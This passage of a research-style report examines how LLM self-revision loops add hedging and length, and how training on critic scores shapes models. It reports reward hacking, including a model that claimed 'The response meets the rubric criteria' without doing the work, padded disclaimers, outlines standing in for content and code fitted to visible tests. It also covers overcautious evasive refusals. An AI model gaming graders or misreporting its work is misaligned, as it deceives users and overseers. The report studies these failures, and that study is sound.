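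| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | Grew, mainly when told to be happier | 0.85 to 0.99 in long runs |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Grew | 0.19 to 0.35 when given a goal |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | Levelled off | 0.43 to 0.55 |

Text can keep changing while its length stays stable, as it did in GPT-4o's run, which Stroganov extended beyond the usual limit to 101 versions. The instructions stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. In version 50, which it described as a "remarkable evolution", GPT-4o kept the same eight sections and swapped words such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" for "Dynamic".

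To test whether such changes made any difference, Stroganov had five of the models answer their own test questions under the old and the new instructions. The same model then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in reverse order. These are the results for the runs aimed at a better version:

| Model | New version better | Old version better | No reliable preference |
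|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' gains came from the first set of instructions they wrote. They made only six later changes in these runs, with evenly split results. GPT-5.1 often preferred the answers it gave under its older instructions because they were more concise and concrete.

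The models judged their own output, so the test shows only which differences they could detect. The Claude models also rejected about 70% of their own drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. Discarding revisions may help a model stop, but other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

Grok-4's small edits added up. It kept adding to a list of values, sometimes with changes as minor as inserting "health literacy", and in one run the list grew from 78 words to 212. However, instructions for a model are a different kind of text from reports or papers, and Stroganov did not count hedges.

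### What is known by round

Arrows separate successive rounds, starting with the first draft. A question mark means there is no figure for that round, and a dash means there are no figures by round.

| Text | Length | Hedging | Critic's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, polishing only | Stable after 2 or 3 rounds | — | No critic | — |
| Research paragraphs, GPT-6-astra | 128 → ≈246 → ? → 312 words | 0.04 → 1.87 → 1.61 → 1.67 ungrounded per 100 words | — | — |
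| Research paragraphs, Claude Opus 5.5 | 128 → ? → ? → ≈315 words | 0.04 → 0.54 → 0.64 → 0.70 ungrounded per 100 words | — | — |
| Laptop reports with a second draft | 1,000 → 1,038 words | 3.50 → 5.45 hedges per 1,000 words | — | — |
| Data-science papers | 3,600 → 3,900 → 4,300 words | — | 59% → ≈72% → 76% | — |
| Economics papers | 5,563 → ? → ? → 7,282 words (one paper) | — | 4.8 → 5.9 → 6.3 (final draft) | — |
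| Sarcasm analyses | About the same | — | — | 82.5% → 84.0% → 84.1% → 83.8% → 84.1% → 84.2% |

Hedging, scores and accuracy all changed most in the first revision. Length was less consistent, since the data-science papers grew more in the second revision than in the first.

No row has round-by-round figures for hedging alongside either accuracy or the critic's score. We therefore don't know whether hedging levels off when a text stops becoming more accurate, or whether a critic's score keeps rising because of added caveats.

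Accuracy can also take many rounds to settle. In Javaji and colleagues' twelve-turn mathematics runs, Llama 3.1 8B, when told to elaborate, made much of its progress in later turns. Stopping after one revision would have missed those gains.

### Three meanings of stopping

A loop can stop in at least three senses, and one does not guarantee the others:

- *The edits become small*, as in the abstracts.
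- *The style measure levels off*, as GPT-6-astra's rate of ungrounded qualifications did after the first round of review.
- *The critic stops objecting*, because it approves the draft or has nothing more to ask for.

Small edits can keep moving a text in one direction, as Grok-4's did. Measures of meaning can also fail to show this drift. When Javaji and colleagues had models develop research ideas, the change in meaning from one turn to the next was small and steady by turn 5, even in the runs where Llama's text grew more than 16-fold.

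A style measure can stay level even when the edits are large, as in GPT-4o's instructions. When the text is growing, a level density also means a rising count, as in GPT-6-astra's paragraphs.

A critic can keep objecting after the edits have become trivial. *AstroReview (2025)*, which describes a system for reviewing and revising telescope proposals, reports that the writer sometimes made nearly identical edits while the reviewer repeated much the same comments. Replies can also give a critic more to criticise. In an early test by Song, a reviewer that saw the author's replies sometimes criticised a reply instead of the text under review.

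Some critics eventually stop objecting. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a reviewing model checked translations of mathematical texts into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. It accepted three of the 14 sections at the first review, seven at the second, three at the third and one at the fourth. This reviewer had a definite task and could accept a section outright. *FormaTheoria* acknowledges that the reviewer's approval doesn't prove the translations were faithful.

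Agachan and colleagues found that the manager ended the work before reaching the limit and without the critic's approval of the report in 13 of the 43 laptop runs where it could order rewrites. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) therefore treats a stable meaning and the critic's approval as separate reasons to stop.

### How a text settles while over-qualified

A text settles when the loop no longer changes it, or when additions and deletions balance. Neither requires the text to be good. Suppose that in each round the writer deletes a share *d* of the unnecessary qualifications already in the text and then adds *a* new ones in response to the critic. If the text has *u*ₜ of them after round *t*, then

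$$u_{t+1} = (1-d)\,u_t + a$$

If the writer adds *a* qualifications per round and deletes a fraction *d* of the old ones, the number settles at *a*/*d*. For example, if the writer adds four and deletes half of the old ones each round, a draft that starts with none has 4 after one round, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and approaches 8. The count then stays near 8 while the text keeps changing, because the writer still adds and deletes about four qualifications each round.

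Real revision loops probably add more than they delete at first, because a critic asked for weaknesses is more likely to request a caveat than to object to one. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the AI reviewers lowered their marks when the qualifications disappeared.

A text can also stop changing while its qualifications remain. The prompt for the abstracts told GPT-5.5 not to change the meaning of any statement. If someone used that prompt on the revised library paragraph, the model could shorten the sentence about the weather but would have to keep the doubt it expresses. The paragraph would soon stop changing, but it would still contain a caveat that nothing in the notes supports.

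It is unclear how much the starting text affects the final amount of hedging. A test could run the same revision loop on a plain and an over-hedged version of one text. If both ended up equally hedged, the loop would be determining the amount of hedging. If the over-hedged version stayed over-hedged, caveats added in an early round could survive every later round.

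## What happens when revised answers are used for training?

Training can teach a model to write in ways that a critic scores highly. In one training run on medical questions, which used a critic's scores as the reward, a model's answers went from meeting about 26% of a rubric's disclaimer items to meeting 60%, while other models judged the answers slightly less safe than before. Training on the revised texts themselves might also make a model hedge more, but no published study appears to measure this.

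### Two ways to train on a revision loop

The loops described so far change only the text, but developers can also change the model by training it on the revised answers.

One way to train on revised answers is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs the original request with the revised draft, leaves out the criticism, and trains the model to write that draft straight away. This makes every part of the draft more likely, so training on the revised library paragraph would push the model towards the sentence about the weather as much as towards the visitor figures.

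The other way is reinforcement learning, which uses the critic's scores as a reward. The model writes several answers to the same request, the critic scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the model isn't limited to copying examples, it can discover phrases that the critic scores highly but that nobody would have written into a target answer.

### What revision did in Constitutional AI

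Anthropic's early method for training harmless models used both ways in sequence. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In each of four rounds, the model criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. In one example, the model first named an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its answer to advise against breaking in and warn of legal trouble. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned another model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

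Researchers scored every draft with models trained on human preferences. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, and the helpfulness score fell. Both changes came from the revision process, before any model was trained on the revised answers.

The fall in helpfulness was partly intended, since the most helpful reply to someone who wants to break into a network is a harmful one. When Bai and colleagues read the drafts, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm. They also warn that high scores are less reliable, so the steady rise in harmlessness doesn't show that four rounds were much better than one.

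In Constitutional AI, writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally an improvement. Criticism made a large difference in the review chains of Liao and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. The revision prompts in Constitutional AI specified what to remove, so even a model that skipped the critique had guidance on which kind of fault to fix.

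Paid raters judged the model fine-tuned on revised answers to be more harmless than the helpful-only model, so at least one effect of revision probably carried over into training. They also judged it less helpful, but that may be because the helpful-only model had gone through reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned one had not. These scores don't measure whether the revised answers, or the fine-tuned model's own answers, contained more hedges.

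### Where the stock phrases came from

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, without revising them, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues used these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a preference model, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

When this stage of training went on too long, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to provocative prompts. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

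Bai and colleagues attribute these phrases to over-training in the reinforcement learning stage, not to revision. But the model had already been trained on revisions before this stage, so it may already have used a few such phrases. They aren't strictly disclaimers, but like disclaimers they fit almost any answer, which helps a model earn reward.

An earlier Anthropic model had learned a different stock reply, "I can't answer that", because raters had rewarded evasive answers. The models from Constitutional AI were almost never evasive. The reward evidently affects both how much caution a model learns and what kind.

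These were models from 2022, and developers have since moved from a few general principles to rubrics written for each question.

### How a rubric makes a disclaimer profitable

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on medical and science questions. Each question came with its own rubric, and a critic decided which items an answer met. The model itself never saw the rubric. If item *k* has weight *w*<sub>k</sub>, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

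$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This form applies to rubrics whose weights are all positive, as they were in the training data. Even an item about errors had a positive weight, which an answer earned by containing no incorrect statements.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 12,956 items in 500 of these rubrics by what they check. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over the medical run with the better of two critics, the share of presence items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For the items about faults, it slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The categories moved very differently:

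| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
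| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers gained more than any other category. They had about a twelfth of the weight in the total score but accounted for roughly a fifth of its rise.

It is easy to see why from the reward. Suppose a rubric's weights add up to 100, with 8 for advising the user to see a doctor and 9 for all the items about faults. Let *p* be the chance that an added sentence earns the disclaimer item, and *q* the chance that it costs the answer all the points for avoiding faults. The expected change in the score, in points out of 100, is

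$$\Delta = 8p - 9q$$

A sentence such as "Talk to your doctor before you change your treatment" is almost never false. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.05, it gains 6.75 points, and it would still gain 2.7 if *q* were 0.5. A new medical fact can also gain points, but the model must have learned that fact, whereas one sentence about seeing a doctor works for thousands of questions.

A penalty for omitting sensible advice can also give a model in training another reason to include warnings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, reproduce an item from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The user has a sore neck from looking at a phone, and the answer loses five points if it doesn't advise the user to seek help for worsening symptoms such as tingling or weakness.

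### Were the extra disclaimers measured?

The increase from 25.6% to 60.4% directly measures how often answers contained the safety statements that the rubrics asked for, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. But Mahmoud and colleagues only infer that stock phrases were enough to earn the points. They did not count disclaimers that no rubric item requested, or check whether the requested ones were useful to the person asking.

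Their ratings suggest that the additions did little good overall. Three recent models compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubrics, and rated them from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
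| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Of the ratings, the safety rating best shows whether the new disclaimers helped. The judges had instructions to give low marks for missing caveats and high marks for appropriate ones, so the rating should have risen if the disclaimers had filled important gaps. It stayed flat, which may be because the answers were already fairly safe or because new factual errors offset any benefit.

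Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, versions that met more disclaimer items tended to be longer. On HealthBench, where disclaimers have more than twice the weight, the share of disclaimer items the same model met rose from 45% to 56%, but its safety rating barely changed (5.11 to 5.14).

Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same kind of judge preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Because the verdict reversed without the rubric, the main problem wasn't that the critic misread it.

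The problems were worse with a weaker critic. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the critic, and to 2.8 times with the better critic, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the items that the critic newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% late in training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

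Mahmoud and colleagues say the link between the rubrics' design and the decline in quality is correlational. They trained only once per setting and never changed the rubric weights to see whether the disclaimers would go away. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had already recommended adding items for common errors and giving correctness more weight than style, but how much this would have helped here is untested.

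This mechanism isn't specific to medicine. A model would presumably learn to qualify its claims if its reward came from the AI reviewers that gave higher marks to research paragraphs with qualified claims.

### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

A model can also learn to generate praise of its own answer for the critic to read. Wang and colleagues found this in October 2026 while comparing two ways to prepare small Qwen2.5 models for reinforcement learning on science questions. In both, the teacher was a larger model that could see the rubric.

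- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the teacher wrote full answers, with instructions to maximize the rubric score but not to mention the rubric. The small model learned to reproduce them.
- In *on-policy distillation*, the small model wrote its own answers, and training brought its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.

Both models then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the critic. After 600 steps, Wang and colleagues searched the answers for references to the rubric and for claims to be correct, complete or long enough. They had the same critic mark the flagged answers again, this time with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that earned each point:

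| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned model described a derivation without giving one, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The critic gave it full marks, while the other model, which wrote out formulas, got 0.648.

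In a separate run, Wang and colleagues left out the instruction to maximize the score. Instead of the claims, the model wrote outlines that listed what an answer should discuss without discussing it. A simple search rule flagged 42.6% of the answers late in training, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate advice, but the drop suggests that much of the content was missing.

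Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and the critic's reward then made common. If they are right, both ways of training contributed. The comparison fits this account but doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of preparation also differ in other ways. For example, the fine-tuned model's word choices were less varied before reinforcement learning began.

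Claims of compliance and hedges are both statements about the answer that can raise its score without adding to its substance. A critic that rewards one may well reward the other, even though they sound like opposites.

### A critic that punishes self-qualification

Moonshot AI went the other way with its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranked its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs, and the rankings served as the reward. Its general criteria favoured short answers that kept to the point and, where the user wanted a choice, named a single option. Two further rules were there to stop the model from gaming the reward:

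- An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question.
- It must not explain why it is a good answer or how it fulfils the request.

The second rule would catch the claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found a year later.

The report is less clear about hedging. Neither rule mentions it, but according to a discussion of their limitations, they prohibit disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong". The critic may have read the second rule broadly, or the printed list may be incomplete.

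The Kimi K2 report also warns that the critic may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The report doesn't test this, since it doesn't measure hedging or calibration with and without the rules. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a token limit, so even a finding that Kimi K2 hedges less than other models would not show which part of the training was responsible.

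Both rewards are crude. The medical rubrics rewarded answers that included a disclaimer, and Kimi K2's critic penalized those that did. Calibration requires a rule that depends on whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and neither of these does.

### Does hedging pass from revised answers into a model?

Researchers could test the effect of training on revised answers directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on first drafts and another on revised versions of the same drafts, then counting the hedges in their answers to new questions. A third copy, trained on drafts that a model had polished without criticism, would show whether the criticism was responsible. Studying finished models can't replace this test, because many of them add hedges when a prompt mentions reviewers, regardless of their training data.

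In one comparison on HealthBench, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 18,000 answers that a teacher model had either revised or left as they were. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had started from revised answers scored highest among the fine-tuned ones. But they report only rubric scores, and HealthBench rewards disclaimers, so some of the gain could come from added caution.

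Other verbal habits do spread this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' fondness for goblins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality. An audit quoted in *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* found that this reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then appeared outside that personality, and OpenAI explains that developers can reinforce it when they reuse a model's outputs as target answers. Hedges could spread by the same route, but they would be harder to notice because an unnecessary "may" is less obviously out of place than a mention of goblins.

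The clearest evidence that target answers can change how a model handles doubt runs in the opposite direction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning five models on 800 of their own solutions each, generated so that they contained no expressions of uncertainty. All the solutions were correct, but every model got worse at a set of 30 competition problems:

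| Model | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

The three Qwen models each solved only two to four fewer problems. The largest model solved 11 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. The models also corrected themselves less often. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own outputs can suppress expressions of doubt and warns that this may lead to confident wrong answers. In both cases the doubt was part of the model's reasoning, where it can prompt the model to recheck a step, whereas a caveat in a finished report comes too late to do that.

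A model can also learn the wording of caution without getting better at correcting its mistakes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers in which it starts off topic, admits the mistake with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and then answers properly. The experimenters mixed these answers into the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, then altered the trained model's internal activity to push it off topic. The more of these examples the model had learned from, the more often it tried to correct itself, but its attempts succeeded no more often than before.

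## Which changes to the loop reduce the drift?

Hedging falls most when the model has fewer doubts to answer. In one experiment, adding one sentence that told the model to ignore doubts from outside its source cut needless defensive statements from 59 to one. Letting judges keep the old text instead of the revision can limit growth in length, and outside checks can correct errors, but no published experiment seems to have tested how either affects hedging. Most remedies can also remove caution that readers need.

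### Telling the writer what to ignore

Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short drafts about business projects into reports of about 500 words. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then counted the needless defensive statements that each report added, such as denials of claims the draft never made. It also counted how many of the drafts' 509 claims survived. A dash means that Chang gives no figure:

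| Instruction or method | Defensive statements added | Claims kept | Unsupported facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the draft | 59 | 80% | 2 |
| "Avoid defensive review" | 16 | 84% | — |
| "Avoid over-defensive writing" | 15 | 79% | — |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 78% | 51 |
| Ignore doubts and claims that are not in the draft | 1 | 96% | — |
| Filter the objections first | 2 | 93% | 0 |

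Banning defensive writing removed most of the defensive statements, but the reports then contained 51 unsupported facts. One example suggests that a model can still express a doubt in another form under the ban. The draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. Without the ban, the model added that delivering the technology alone would not prove the project had met its goals. With the ban, it answered the same objection in positive terms, writing that the company should judge delivery by operational improvements too and that employee readiness was essential.

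The instruction to ignore outside doubts worked better, probably because it specified what to cover rather than which style to avoid. Its drawback is that a real gap in the draft goes unmentioned. The evidence is limited to single expansions of short drafts, assessed by one model, with no human ratings.

### Polishing, or matching claims to the evidence

The change with the strongest evidence over several rounds is asking the model only to polish the text. In Liao and colleagues' control chains, this added almost no qualifications and left the paragraphs slightly shorter. But polishing also leaves overstated claims unchanged, and the doctoral students who read the full papers had judged every change to such claims justified.

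A request to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants sounds like a good compromise. It helped GPT-6-astra, but not GPT-5.5. These are the results next to those for a request to make the paragraph hold up under peer review:

| Writer | Ungrounded per 100 words, peer review | Ungrounded per 100 words, as the evidence warrants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
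| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

GPT-6-astra also retracted half as many claims (3.1% instead of 6.2%) but softened nearly as many (31% instead of 33%). The instruction might work better if the model saw the whole paper instead of a single paragraph.

The wording of a polishing request also affects drift. The *Paper Pilot* test described earlier asked for "compelling" paragraphs, and the text drifted towards overstatement in all 45 cases when no rules tied it to the data. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, added 54 superlatives. A plain request to polish the text avoids the word "compelling", which invites promotional writing.

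*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* proposes protecting important caveats by listing the permitted claims, prohibited claims and required qualifications before revision starts. In its invented example, a writer may say that a programme "is associated with" lower non-participation, but not that the programme "reduces" it. Such a list could limit both overstatement and the needless weakening of claims, but someone who understands the evidence has to write it.

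### Filtering the criticism

Ignoring all outside doubts defeats the purpose of having a critic. Chang therefore also tested a method that lets some objections through:

1. A reviewer lists separate questions about the draft.
2. A filter estimates how likely a careful, knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or challenge the passage in question. It passes on objections above a threshold, 50% by default, and rewrites them as positive goals.
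3. A writer that has not seen the rejected objections receives the draft and the approved goals. It must not go beyond the evidence, answer other doubts or weaken claims that the goals don't mention.
4. Suggestions for further work go into a separate section at the end, which the user can delete.

Keeping the rejected objections away from the writer seems to matter. In an earlier attempt, Chang gave the writer every objection with its estimated probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. An objection rated at 10% still ended up in the report.

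The form of the criticism also matters. When review points combined several issues, the writer kept only 40% of the claims that the criticism didn't address. With one issue per point, it kept 70%. An instruction not to weaken unrelated claims raised the share kept to 88% and cut new defensive statements from five to none. The writer still answered 97 of 100 points.

The filter's main weakness is that it selects objections by how readers are likely to react, not by whether they are correct. An objection to a serious error that most readers would miss could therefore fail to reach the writer. For instance, if an ordinary reader of the library paragraph would not wonder about the gate counter, the useful caveat about hand counting might never be added.

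The filtered reports had one more defensive statement than those written under the simple instruction, and kept slightly fewer claims. That difference is too small to matter, and the filtered reports also had to respond to criticism. However, the assessor's prompt refers to the approved goals, so the assessor may have known which reports came from this method.

### A vote that includes the old text

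Autoreason, the method that SHL0MS and Hermes Agent developed, makes leaving the text unchanged one of the options in every round. Each step uses a new model session that has not seen the earlier discussion:

1. A critic lists problems with the current text, A, without suggesting fixes.
2. A writer revises A to address them, which produces B.
3. Another session combines the best parts of A and B into a third version, AB, without knowing which one is the old text.
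4. Three judges rank A, B and AB, which appear in random order under random labels. First place earns three points, second place two and third place one.
5. The version with the most points becomes the new A. If A ties for first place, it stays.
6. The loop ends when A wins two votes in a row.

Suppose A is the first draft of the library paragraph, B adds the doubts about the weather and other towns, and AB keeps only the caveat about hand counting. The judges might vote like this:

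| Judge | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

A and AB tie with seven points each, so A, the old text, stays. One more win for A in the next round would end the loop. If the third judge had ranked AB first and A second, AB would have won by eight points to six and replaced A.

Requiring two wins before stopping is a compromise between stopping too early and not finishing. In an analysis of 17 runs, stopping after one win would have kept a text that a later version replaced 94% of the time. Requiring three wins left 24% of the runs unfinished, and requiring four left 47%. A text that is later replaced is not necessarily worse than its replacement, though. In one run that continued after two wins, six of seven judges preferred the version from pass 15 to the one from pass 25.

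### When the vote helped and when it failed

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent compared the method with the four simpler loops described earlier. Seven model judges ranked the final texts, and the table gives their total points. The maximum is 35, except for Haiku 3.5, where it is 42 because the judges also ranked an unrevised draft.

| Writer and task | Autoreason | Critique-and-revise | Harsh critic | Conservative | "Improve this" |
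|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, five open tasks (average) | 27.8 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Haiku 3.5, three tasks (average) | 42.0 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 24.3 | 15.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, design of a notification system | 7 | 31 | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 500-word pitch | 30 | 10 | 13 | 25 | 27 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 600-word incident report | 26 | 12 | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 500-word policy memo | 31 | 14 | 7 | 27 | 26 |

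Autoreason got the maximum score with Haiku 3.5 but came last with the stronger Sonnet 4.6 on an open-ended task. Sonnet 4.6 kept producing combined versions that the judges preferred to the old text, which won only six of 50 votes, and the loop never stopped on its own. Although the judges preferred most of the individual changes, they ranked the final text below all four alternatives, so a series of apparent improvements can still produce a poor result.

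Requiring a new version to win the vote by at least two points made the loop stop at pass 15, but did not fix the quality. In a new comparison of seven texts, the final text scored 23 out of 49, compared with 43 for critique-and-revise. Telling the judges to watch for unnecessary expansion did not make the loop stop.

A 500-word limit and eight fixed facts gave Sonnet 4.6 much less room to add material. Its pitch settled after ten passes and came first, though at 632 words it was 26% over the limit. The success was less reliable than it looks, since none of five repeat runs on the policy memo settled within 25 passes, and their final lengths ranged from 481 to 853 words. On the incident report, which had a fixed structure, the instruction to make minimal changes did better than Autoreason.

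The vote limits growth in length but doesn't prevent it. Four of the five runs of Sonnet 4's business plan settled, ending at between 1,451 and 1,660 words, while critique-and-revise reached 2,225.

### Minimal editing won at equal length

To check whether the judges simply liked longer texts, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent cut the final versions of the business plan to at most 1,465 words, the median length. Seven judges then compared them in pairs. Autoreason beat each of critique-and-revise, the harsh critic and "improve this" by seven votes to none. It lost by six votes to one to the conservative loop, which made minimal edits.

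This reverses the result for the full-length plan, where Autoreason received a perfect 35 points and the conservative loop only 21. Length or extra content probably explains part of that earlier lead. But cutting the plans to size may have removed the end of Autoreason's plan while leaving the shorter conservative plan complete, and the judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Asking each method to write a plan of the same length would be a fairer test.

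Autoreason also needs more model calls, typically 60 to 150 per text at about six per pass, compared with about 15 for a simple loop. In one comparison, critique-and-revise scored 16 out of 21 after 15 passes, slightly more than Autoreason's 15 after about 90 calls. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the passes needed for the business plan from 14 or 15 to five.

Model judges decided all these writing results. Sonnet 4 usually judged both the drafts inside the loop and the final texts, which favours a method that selects texts Sonnet 4 rates highly. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent have prepared anonymised texts for human raters, but report no human ratings. Tests on programming problems gave more objective results, but they used a version of Autoreason that analyses failures and has no vote. With Sonnet 4.6, this version solved 77% of the problems and six independent attempts solved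 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody counted hedges in these texts. The vote could even increase hedging, since the prompt for step-by-step judging includes a question about whether the claims are "defensible", and AI reviewers with a similar question rewarded qualifications. The same prompt includes a question about whether the detail is bloated, which could reduce hedging.

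### One outside check in ten rounds

A critic can also bring in facts from outside the text. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reports a small test of GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old. The models worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half the sequences they only reviewed their own answers, and in the other half they also received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact.

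Without a check, the average edit distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly. In sequences with a check, the edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

This shows that new information led to larger edits, but not that the edits were corrections. Almost any new text in the prompt might have had the same effect, and a control with an irrelevant fact would have tested this. The experiment also provides little evidence about drift as defined here, because length stayed stable in these loops and DeVilling did not count hedges.

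### Revising only when a check fails

Checks can also be used to decide whether to revise at all. Agachan and colleagues recommend this for their laptop reports, but did not test it. *What to Format and How* (2026) tests it on document formatting. Repeating only the tool calls that had failed helped Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.6 a little and made no difference to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When the models re-examined their own output instead, results were unchanged or slightly worse, because the models found faults in correct formatting and made unnecessary changes.

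This suggests that a definite failure is a better reason to revise than a critic's dissatisfaction. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes loops that respond to a failed check by starting again or returning to an earlier version instead of rewriting, which avoids adding a caveat to answer each objection. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* advises using computing power for independent attempts or outside checks, since repeated self-revision brought almost no gain after the first pass.

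Another model can also decide whether to revise. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (2024) had a small model ask questions to decide whether an answer needed revision, then ranked the revised answer against the original. This improved results by five percentage points over ordinary self-revision on two sets of reasoning questions, though the models it used are now old.

Real feedback still doesn't guarantee a better result. In the programming experiment by SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, the critique-and-revise loop included the results of some tests. With Sonnet 4.6, the revised code passed those tests on 88% of problems, compared with 81% for six independent attempts. On hidden tests, the figures were 74% and 73%, so the revisions had mostly fitted the code to the visible tests.

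A model can make a text pass a fact check by removing the claims that are hard to support. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much of the original answer's supported content remains and how many supported claims are new.

Checks can take little compute when a program can perform them. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), checking a mathematical identity takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and needs no second model, so most of the extra tokens come from the revision that follows. Checking whether longer opening hours caused a rise in library visits is much harder. A loop that revises only after a failed check would leave claims of that kind unchanged, even if they were overstated.

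### Stopping sooner

Stopping the loop when edits become small saves computing power but does little to reduce hedging, because most of the hedging appeared in the first revision, before such a rule could take effect. The rule may also never apply. When Stroganov had GPT-4o revise prompts, the wording kept changing.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tested a rule that stops the loop when the measured change in meaning, rather than wording, stays below a threshold for two rounds in a row. Llama 3.1 8B served as both writer and critic for 60 questions with source passages. On average, the loop ran for 3.9 rounds instead of the usual six and used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality.

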